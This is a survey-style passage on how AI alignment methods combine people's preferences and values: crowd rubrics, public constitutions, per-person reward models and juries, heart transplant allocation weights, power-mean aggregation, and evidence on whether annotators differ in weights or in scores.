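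The criteria can also conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the response should avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another was that it should include relevant Islamic context. Both had positive average ratings. A shorter version of each rubric therefore keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria and weights them equally. The short version for this prompt omits both. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They offer the scores mainly as a diagnostic and research tool, and say that no single way of aggregating preferences is correct.

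### Principles from the public

Some developers train a model to follow a written set of principles, often called a constitution. If the public votes on each principle separately, the method is values-first, and the Ostrogorski paradox can arise. A majority could support every principle in one constitution and still prefer the behavior that results from another.

Such a vote also leaves open what to do when principles conflict. Suppose 90% of voters approve "be honest" and 90% approve "be kind". When an honest answer will hurt someone, whoever applies the principles has to decide how to weigh them, and during training that is often another AI model. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about constitutional methods, including Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project that used public input. The principles in these methods are already aggregated, but resolving conflicts between them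 still takes discretion.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) instead used about 1,000 people's rankings of whole responses to propose changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the existing document and agreed with people about 80% of the time. Researchers and AI models then looked for patterns in the disagreements and turned those patterns into proposed rules. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the rules, deferred others and rejected the rest.

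The participants therefore combined values themselves when they ranked responses, but the process then had to break those rankings down to find general rules. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged behaviors in isolation, for example, judging erotic content without considering children's safety. It also did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI used the public's input as evidence of what people wanted, but decided itself how much each principle should count.

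### Whether combining people settles how to combine values

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish two tasks. Social aggregation combines the judgments of different people, and moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on a choice. Developers often turn to social aggregation because there is no agreed moral theory for weighing the considerations. Baum and Slavkovik argue that moral aggregation is still needed and that this approach "merely relocates it", often to where it is hard to see.

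Their main example is a system that must decide whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child during a war. Protecting children favors removing it. Its historical importance and its place in the public domain favor keeping it. Counting the considerations gives 2 to 1 for keeping the photograph. If any consideration can veto an option, neither option is permissible. A survey of a thousand people would produce a verdict, but each of them would have to weigh the same considerations somehow.

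The argument fits all four designs, though the weighing ends up in different hands:

| Design | Who weighs the values | How people are combined |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons | Each annotator | Borda score, or majority contests |
| A score for each value | Usually the developer | Within each value, or through a written policy |
| Crowd-written rubrics | Participants, then the scoring formula | Average rating of each criterion |
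| Public principles | Whoever applies them to a case | Vote or review of each principle |

The objection that pooled comparisons relocate the weighing of values is weak, because someone who favors people-first aggregation wants each person to do that weighing. A stronger objection is that the comparisons don't record how annotators weighed the values, so nobody can tell from the choices whether they preferred a response for its honesty or its length. The developer also decides who the annotators are, which responses they see and which voting rule to use when fitting the reward model. Baum and Slavkovik say that these are moral decisions too, and the example with three different winners supports this.

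Separate scores make the weighing easier to inspect, since anyone can read $h \cdot s$ and dispute it. But the developer chooses the formula, and part of the weighing happens earlier, inside scores such as helpfulness. The charge of opacity applies most strongly to principles chosen by public vote, because the vote is visible and looks democratic, but a model makes the hard trade-offs later, case by case, when it applies the principles.

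Baum and Slavkovik want the assumptions to be explicit and open to challenge, but they don't conclude that developers should stop consulting people. They also think some choices shouldn't go to a group at all. If someone wants their own phone to block images of nudity, averaging other users' views about what is acceptable would violate that person's autonomy.

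## Reward models that represent people or groups separately

A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons does not record who preferred what. Developers can instead keep this information, learn a separate reward function for each person or group, and then combine the functions. This is people-first aggregation that keeps individual judgments visible.

The difficulty is that one person supplies far too few comparisons to train a reward model from scratch. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, deal with this by assuming that people's reward functions share most of their structure. Everybody's comparisons together determine a set of numerical components for each response. A person's own comparisons determine only how much weight that person gives to each component. If $c_k(x)$ is component $k$ of response $x$, person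 $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(x) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, c_k(x).$$

This looks like the formula for an overall judgment, but the component scores have no subscript for the person, so everyone has the same scores and differs only in weights. For plain averages, the two orders of aggregation then both give $\sum_k \bar{w}_k\, c_k(x)$, as noted earlier.

The assumption is weaker than it looks, because a learned component need not correspond to a value anyone could name. Suppose one reader finds blunt remarks frank and another finds them rude. The method could learn a component for bluntness and give it a positive weight for the first reader and a negative one for the second, which turns a disagreement about scores into a disagreement about weights. With as many components as people, it could reproduce any set of judgments, since each person's reward could be its own component. Averaging weights over learned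 components is therefore people-first aggregation. It doesn't show what would happen if the same people scored frankness and warmth and the group pooled the scores for each value.

### A jury of reward models

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses shared components to build a system that can follow changes in people's values:

1. Learn the components and the personal weights from a large set of comparisons that records who made each one.
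2. For each prompt, have the AI propose several different responses. A "jury" of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. As values change, put a few of the original questions to new people, fit only their weights, and add them to the pool of jurors.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated people. The components were six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose plausible distributions of weights for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, drew jurors from them, and estimated each juror's weights from 20 comparisons. The estimated rewards ranked 86% to 91% of response pairs in the same order as the true rewards.

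Juries of 30 then voted on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came from different centuries, the rules agreed on one of the three questions. On gender equality, counting first choices usually elected the response that the 16th-century jury preferred, while the Borda count usually elected the 20th-century jury's choice. Freedman chose the weights by hand, so these results illustrate the method but don't show how real people would vote.

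Because the jury votes, it can choose a different response than averaging the jurors' weights would, even though the jurors share every component score. Suppose response A leads B by one point on the first component and trails by one point on the second. Two jurors each give the components weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and a third gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The first two prefer A by 0.2, and the third prefers B by 0.8. A wins the vote, but the average weights, about 0.43 and 0.57, favor B.

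Voting does avoid one problem with averages. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person who chooses very consistently gets larger weights than one who wavers, even if both care about the components in the same proportions. Averaging the weights would therefore give the consistent person more say. Freedman points out that a ranking depends only on the proportions.

### Average weights for heart transplants

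The clearest case of shared scores comes from medicine. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people what a national system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. In each question, participants compared two sets of results for the whole system, whereas earlier surveys had asked which of two patients should get an organ. Each set listed the years of life gained per donor, such as 9.7 or 10.4, and five other outcomes. An algorithm chose each question based on the previous answers and needed about 40 questions per person.

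The average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, 0.10 for the transplant rate among biologically disadvantaged patients, 0.09 for the rate among socioeconomically disadvantaged patients, and 0.04 for the distance hearts travel. Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy to maximize the total with these weights. On data from April to December 2019, it achieved 95% of the total possible for a planner who knew the future. The current US policy achieved 66%, and a policy that gave each heart to the patient with the most years to gain achieved 92%, so most of the improvement over the current policy comes from the outcome with the largest weight.

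Averaging the weights here is the same as maximizing people's average welfare, because everyone has to accept the one number that a simulator supplies for each outcome. The survey also fixes which direction counts as better. Somebody who thinks a higher transplant rate for one group is unfair to other patients can give that outcome a weight of zero, but can't count it as a loss. Each further point of survival also has to be worth as much as the last. People who disagree with either assumption score the outcomes differently, even if they agree on every statistic.

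Each participant made ten further choices, which give some idea of how well the straight-line model fits. It predicted 75.8% of them exactly, or 91.2% if near-ties within 0.1 count as correct. Language models that were also given participants' written explanations did no better. Some of the remaining errors could be noise, and some could come from participants interpreting outcomes in their own way.

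The average also depends on how one scales each person's weights, because the scaling affects how much influence each person has. The paper's derivation scales them so that their squares sum to one. Someone who cares about a single outcome then has a total weight of 1, while someone who cares equally about all six has a total of about 2.45 and so more influence on the average. Zilberstein and colleagues note that the same derivation would work with any common scaling, including one that makes the weights sum to one.

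### Groups with their own power means

*Projection Optimization* comes closest to the question of order, because it has several values and several groups and lets both steps depart from plain averages. All groups share the score $z_k$ on each value. Group $g$ has its own weights and its own exponent, and judges the scores by a weighted power mean:

$$u_g(z) = \Big(\sum_k w_{gk}\, z_k^{\,p_g}\Big)^{1/p_g}, \qquad p_g \le 1.$$

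One group might take a plain average ($p_g = 1$) while another looks only at the lowest score ($p_g = -\infty$). Each group also has a target $c_g$ and is satisfied by any scores with $u_g(z) \ge c_g$. Let $d_g(z)$ be the ordinary straight-line distance from the current scores to the nearest scores that satisfy group $g$. The method offers two ways to combine the groups. *Consensus* looks for the policy whose scores are closest to satisfying every group at once. The alternative minimizes a total of the groups' shortfalls, called a malfare function:

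$$\Big(\sum_g \zeta_g\, d_g(z)^{2q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad q \ge 1.$$

Each $\zeta_g$ is group $g$'s share of influence. With $q = 1$ this is a weighted sum of squared distances, and larger values of $q$ put more emphasis on the group furthest from its target.

Training a model directly on such a formula is expensive, and a developer would have to repeat it whenever a group changed its exponent. The method replaces it with a series of weighted sums:

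1. Train one policy for each value, for example one for harmlessness and one for humor.
2. Mix these policies using a set of weights, equal at first. The mixture multiplies the policies' probabilities for each response, raised to the power of the weights, and rescales.
3. Estimate the mixture's average score on each value.
4. Find the nearest scores that meet the target. The direction from the current scores to that point gives new weights.
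5. Average these with the weights from earlier rounds and return to step 2.

Suppose the current averages are 1.6 for harmlessness and 0.4 for humor, and a group wants both to be at least 1. The nearest acceptable averages are 1.6 and 1, so the new direction puts all its weight on humor. The steps lead toward the target because exponents of at most 1 make the target convex, meaning any average of two acceptable sets of scores is also acceptable.

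The experiments used a small language model, Llama 2 7B, and seven rounds of this procedure. In the main test of consensus, one hypothetical group had an exponent of 0.5 and a target of 1.3, and the other wanted both harmlessness and humor to be at least 1. The comparison method trained on the lowest of several rewards. The table gives the final distance from satisfying both groups, so lower is better:

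| First group's weight on harmlessness (the rest is on humor) | Projection method | Lowest-reward method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 1.34 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The projection method does better in three of the five rows, and its largest miss is smaller than the other method's. In a second test, with helpfulness in place of humor, it does better in four of five. In that test, however, the second group asked only that no score be negative, which the first group's target already required, so in practice the test involves only the first group's wishes. The paper reports no experiment with the malfare function.

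The paper first defines the power mean for a single response, but the algorithm applies it to average scores over many responses. A policy that is funny but harmful half the time and harmless but dull the other half could therefore satisfy a group that wants both qualities, even though no single response would. Diamond's coin example involves the same choice of whether to average rewards before or after combining them.

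Since the groups share scores, pooling each value across groups changes nothing, so the values-first order only pools the groups' weights, exponents and targets. If all groups have the same exponent, and the developer also combines their judgments by a power mean with that exponent, the two orders agree however much the weights differ. Under consensus, the orders can disagree even when every group uses a plain weighted average. Suppose one group weights two values 0.9 and 0.1, the other reverses those weights, and each wants an overall score of 4. Scores of 8 and 0 meet that target under the average weights of 0.5 each, but give the second group only 0.8.

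The shortfalls also implicitly give some groups more influence than others. For a group that uses a weighted average, the distance to its target is the gap in its overall judgment divided by $\sqrt{\sum_k w_{gk}^2}$, where $w_{gk}$ is the weight group $g$ gives to value $k$. With two values, a one-point gap counts as 1 for a group that cares about only one value and as 1.41 for a group that cares about both equally. The scaling in the heart study favors people with even weights by the same factor.

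### The worst-off group and the worst-served value

A minimum can protect groups or values, and the formula looks the same either way. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the two cases. Quality dimensions such as helpfulness and safety are fixed in advance, while the people with a stake in an answer vary from query to query and may want incompatible things.

The two kinds of protection can select different responses. Suppose two groups share the scores below, and their weights for frankness and warmth are 0.9 and 0.1 for group 1 and 0.6 and 0.4 for group 2:

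| Response | Frankness, warmth | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average of groups | Worst-off group | Worst-served value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 2 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 7.25 | 6.2 | 2 |
| B | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 10, 0 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 0 |

The average picks C, protecting the worst-off group picks A, and protecting the worst-served value picks B, although both groups like B least.

B still has one advantage. No weighting of the scores in a row can produce an overall judgment below the lowest score, so B guarantees at least 5 to every conceivable group, including one that cares only about warmth. Protecting the worst-off group helps only the groups that the developer has identified. A developer who doesn't know the users well might therefore want B's guarantee, but one who does has little reason to pick B. The guarantee also depends on people agreeing on the scores. If 5 is an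 average of different people's warmth scores, some people may rate B's warmth lower than 5.

Some methods protect groups over time. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares the average, the minimum and the maximum of the groups' rewards with an adaptive rule, which *APPA* (2026) also uses. The adaptive rule takes the plain average while the groups are doing about equally well. Otherwise it gives each group a weight $\alpha_g$, larger for groups that training has served badly so far, and computes

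$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big).$$

Under this rule, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a response worth 1 to the neglected group and 0 to the other scores 0.34, while a response worth 0.5 to both scores 0.25. A minimum would rank them the other way round. The rule favours pleasing the neglected group fully now and letting the weights shift later, which is closer to taking turns than to compromise.

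### Whether people differ in weights or in scores

If annotators disagreed only about weights, developers who average could ignore the order. The evidence on this is mixed.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to compare pairs of responses overall and on two or three attributes, such as which response was more specific. Across 23 cases, pairs of raters agreed on 92.3% of the attribute comparisons but only 62.1% of the overall ones, which suggests that they weighted the attributes differently. But the researchers chose cases whose differences were easy to inspect. The raters also said only which response had more of an attribute, not how much more, so their scores could still differ.

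The same study used 21 language models to judge about 50,000 pairs of responses on 87 attributes. Excluding two unreliable models, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. This figure covers only the roughly 22% of comparisons where both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. If "no clear difference" counts as an answer, agreement beyond chance is lower for attributes than for overall choices. Agreement also varied widely by attribute. Judges that disagreed overall agreed 91.5% of the time about which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more accurate.

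*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found much more disagreement about scores. Seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories on five qualities and overall. Pairs of readers agreed on 51.9% of overall choices and on 52% to 59% of choices about single qualities. Chance agreement would be 50%. The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to readers weighting the qualities differently, and its statistical models do suggest that they did. But different weights can't be the whole explanation, because readers barely agreed even on single qualities, such as which story was more engaging. The stories were also close in quality, so assuming that people share the same scores may work better when the differences between responses are obvious.

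People can disagree about a score for several reasons. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers judged the look of AI-generated graphics on five qualities. For each quality, the pair who disagreed most included the same designer, which suggests one unusual judge more than rival camps. People also use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of their ratings at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Someone who uses the extremes widens the differences between their scores, which gives them more influence on an average.

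Some disagreement between people arises because individuals answer the same question inconsistently. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows how to separate this out by asking some people the same question twice. If two different people disagree 40% of the time and one person asked twice gives different answers 30% of the time, only the extra 10 points reflect lasting differences between people. The evidence from asking people for their reasons is less conclusive so far. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), the link between annotators' stated reasons and their agreement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

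No published study appears to have compared both orders of aggregation using the same people's scores and weights for AI responses. The story data come close. Readers preferred DeepSeek-R1's stories to DeepSeek-V3's on three of the five qualities. R1 gets 52% of the votes if all five qualities count equally, but it got only 42.9% of the overall votes. Uncertainty in the data and the readers' own weights could each explain the reversal, since V3's clearest lead was on engagement, which may matter more to readers than the other qualities.

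A proper test would need the same people to score the same responses on every value, using a scale with shared examples for its main points. Researchers would also need to ask them separately about trade-offs, such as how many points of warmth would make up for losing one point of frankness, because errors in the scores would affect any value weights inferred from overall choices. They could then check each person's total against that person's overall choices, and repeat questions to estimate how much of the variation is noise. With these data, they could calculate the covariance between weights and scores and count how often the order of aggregation changes the winner. The surveys by Ali and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues each contain part of these data, but from different people.

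### Data, privacy and strategic answers

Twenty comparisons per person were enough for Freedman's simulated jurors, and the heart study needed between 17 and 74. People who quit that survey did so after about eight questions on average. The comparison counts are this low only because the models are so simple. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if people's judgments can be any function that rises with each outcome, the number of questions needed to find the best option can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. A method that lets helpfulness count only when a response is safe would need either more data or a specific assumption about how helpfulness and safety interact.

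Grouping people reduces the data needed but introduces other errors. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that finer groups leave fewer people to estimate each group's views from. Broad groups can hide mistakes. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large one prefer an answer, a model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second still matches the overall 50%. Predicting individual users' preferences accurately doesn't solve this either, because those users may not represent the population.

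Personal weights are also sensitive, because six numbers for how much someone cares about values such as authority, purity and equality amount to a moral profile. Federated training reduces this exposure by leaving each group's data with the group and sending only its rewards to a central server. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe an approach that doesn't need to know who the annotators are. It learns a collection of reward functions such that, for any two responses, the share of functions that score one higher matches the share of annotators who preferred it.

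Without annotator identities, however, we can't tell which opinions the same person holds. Suppose half the annotators prefer A to B on one prompt, and half prefer C to D on another. The people who prefer A may also prefer C, or they may prefer D, and the data fit both cases. If the system answers with A and C, half the people get neither of their preferred answers in the first case, while everyone gets one in the second. We need to know which case holds to apply a rule that protects the worst-off group.

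Representing people separately also makes it clearer to them how they could manipulate the result. In Freedman's jury, only rankings count, so people gain nothing by exaggerating how strong their preferences are, but they can still gain by reporting a false ranking. Park and colleagues borrow a solution from auctions. People report what probability they would give each answer, and the system attaches a penalty to each report, set so that people do best by reporting honestly. The guarantee assumes that people care only about the penalty and how close the combined opinion is to their own.

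Simple averages have no such protection, so one person can strongly affect the result when there are few participants. In a group of 26, like the one in the heart study, one respondent who put all their weight on travel distance could nearly double its average weight, from 0.04 to about 0.08.
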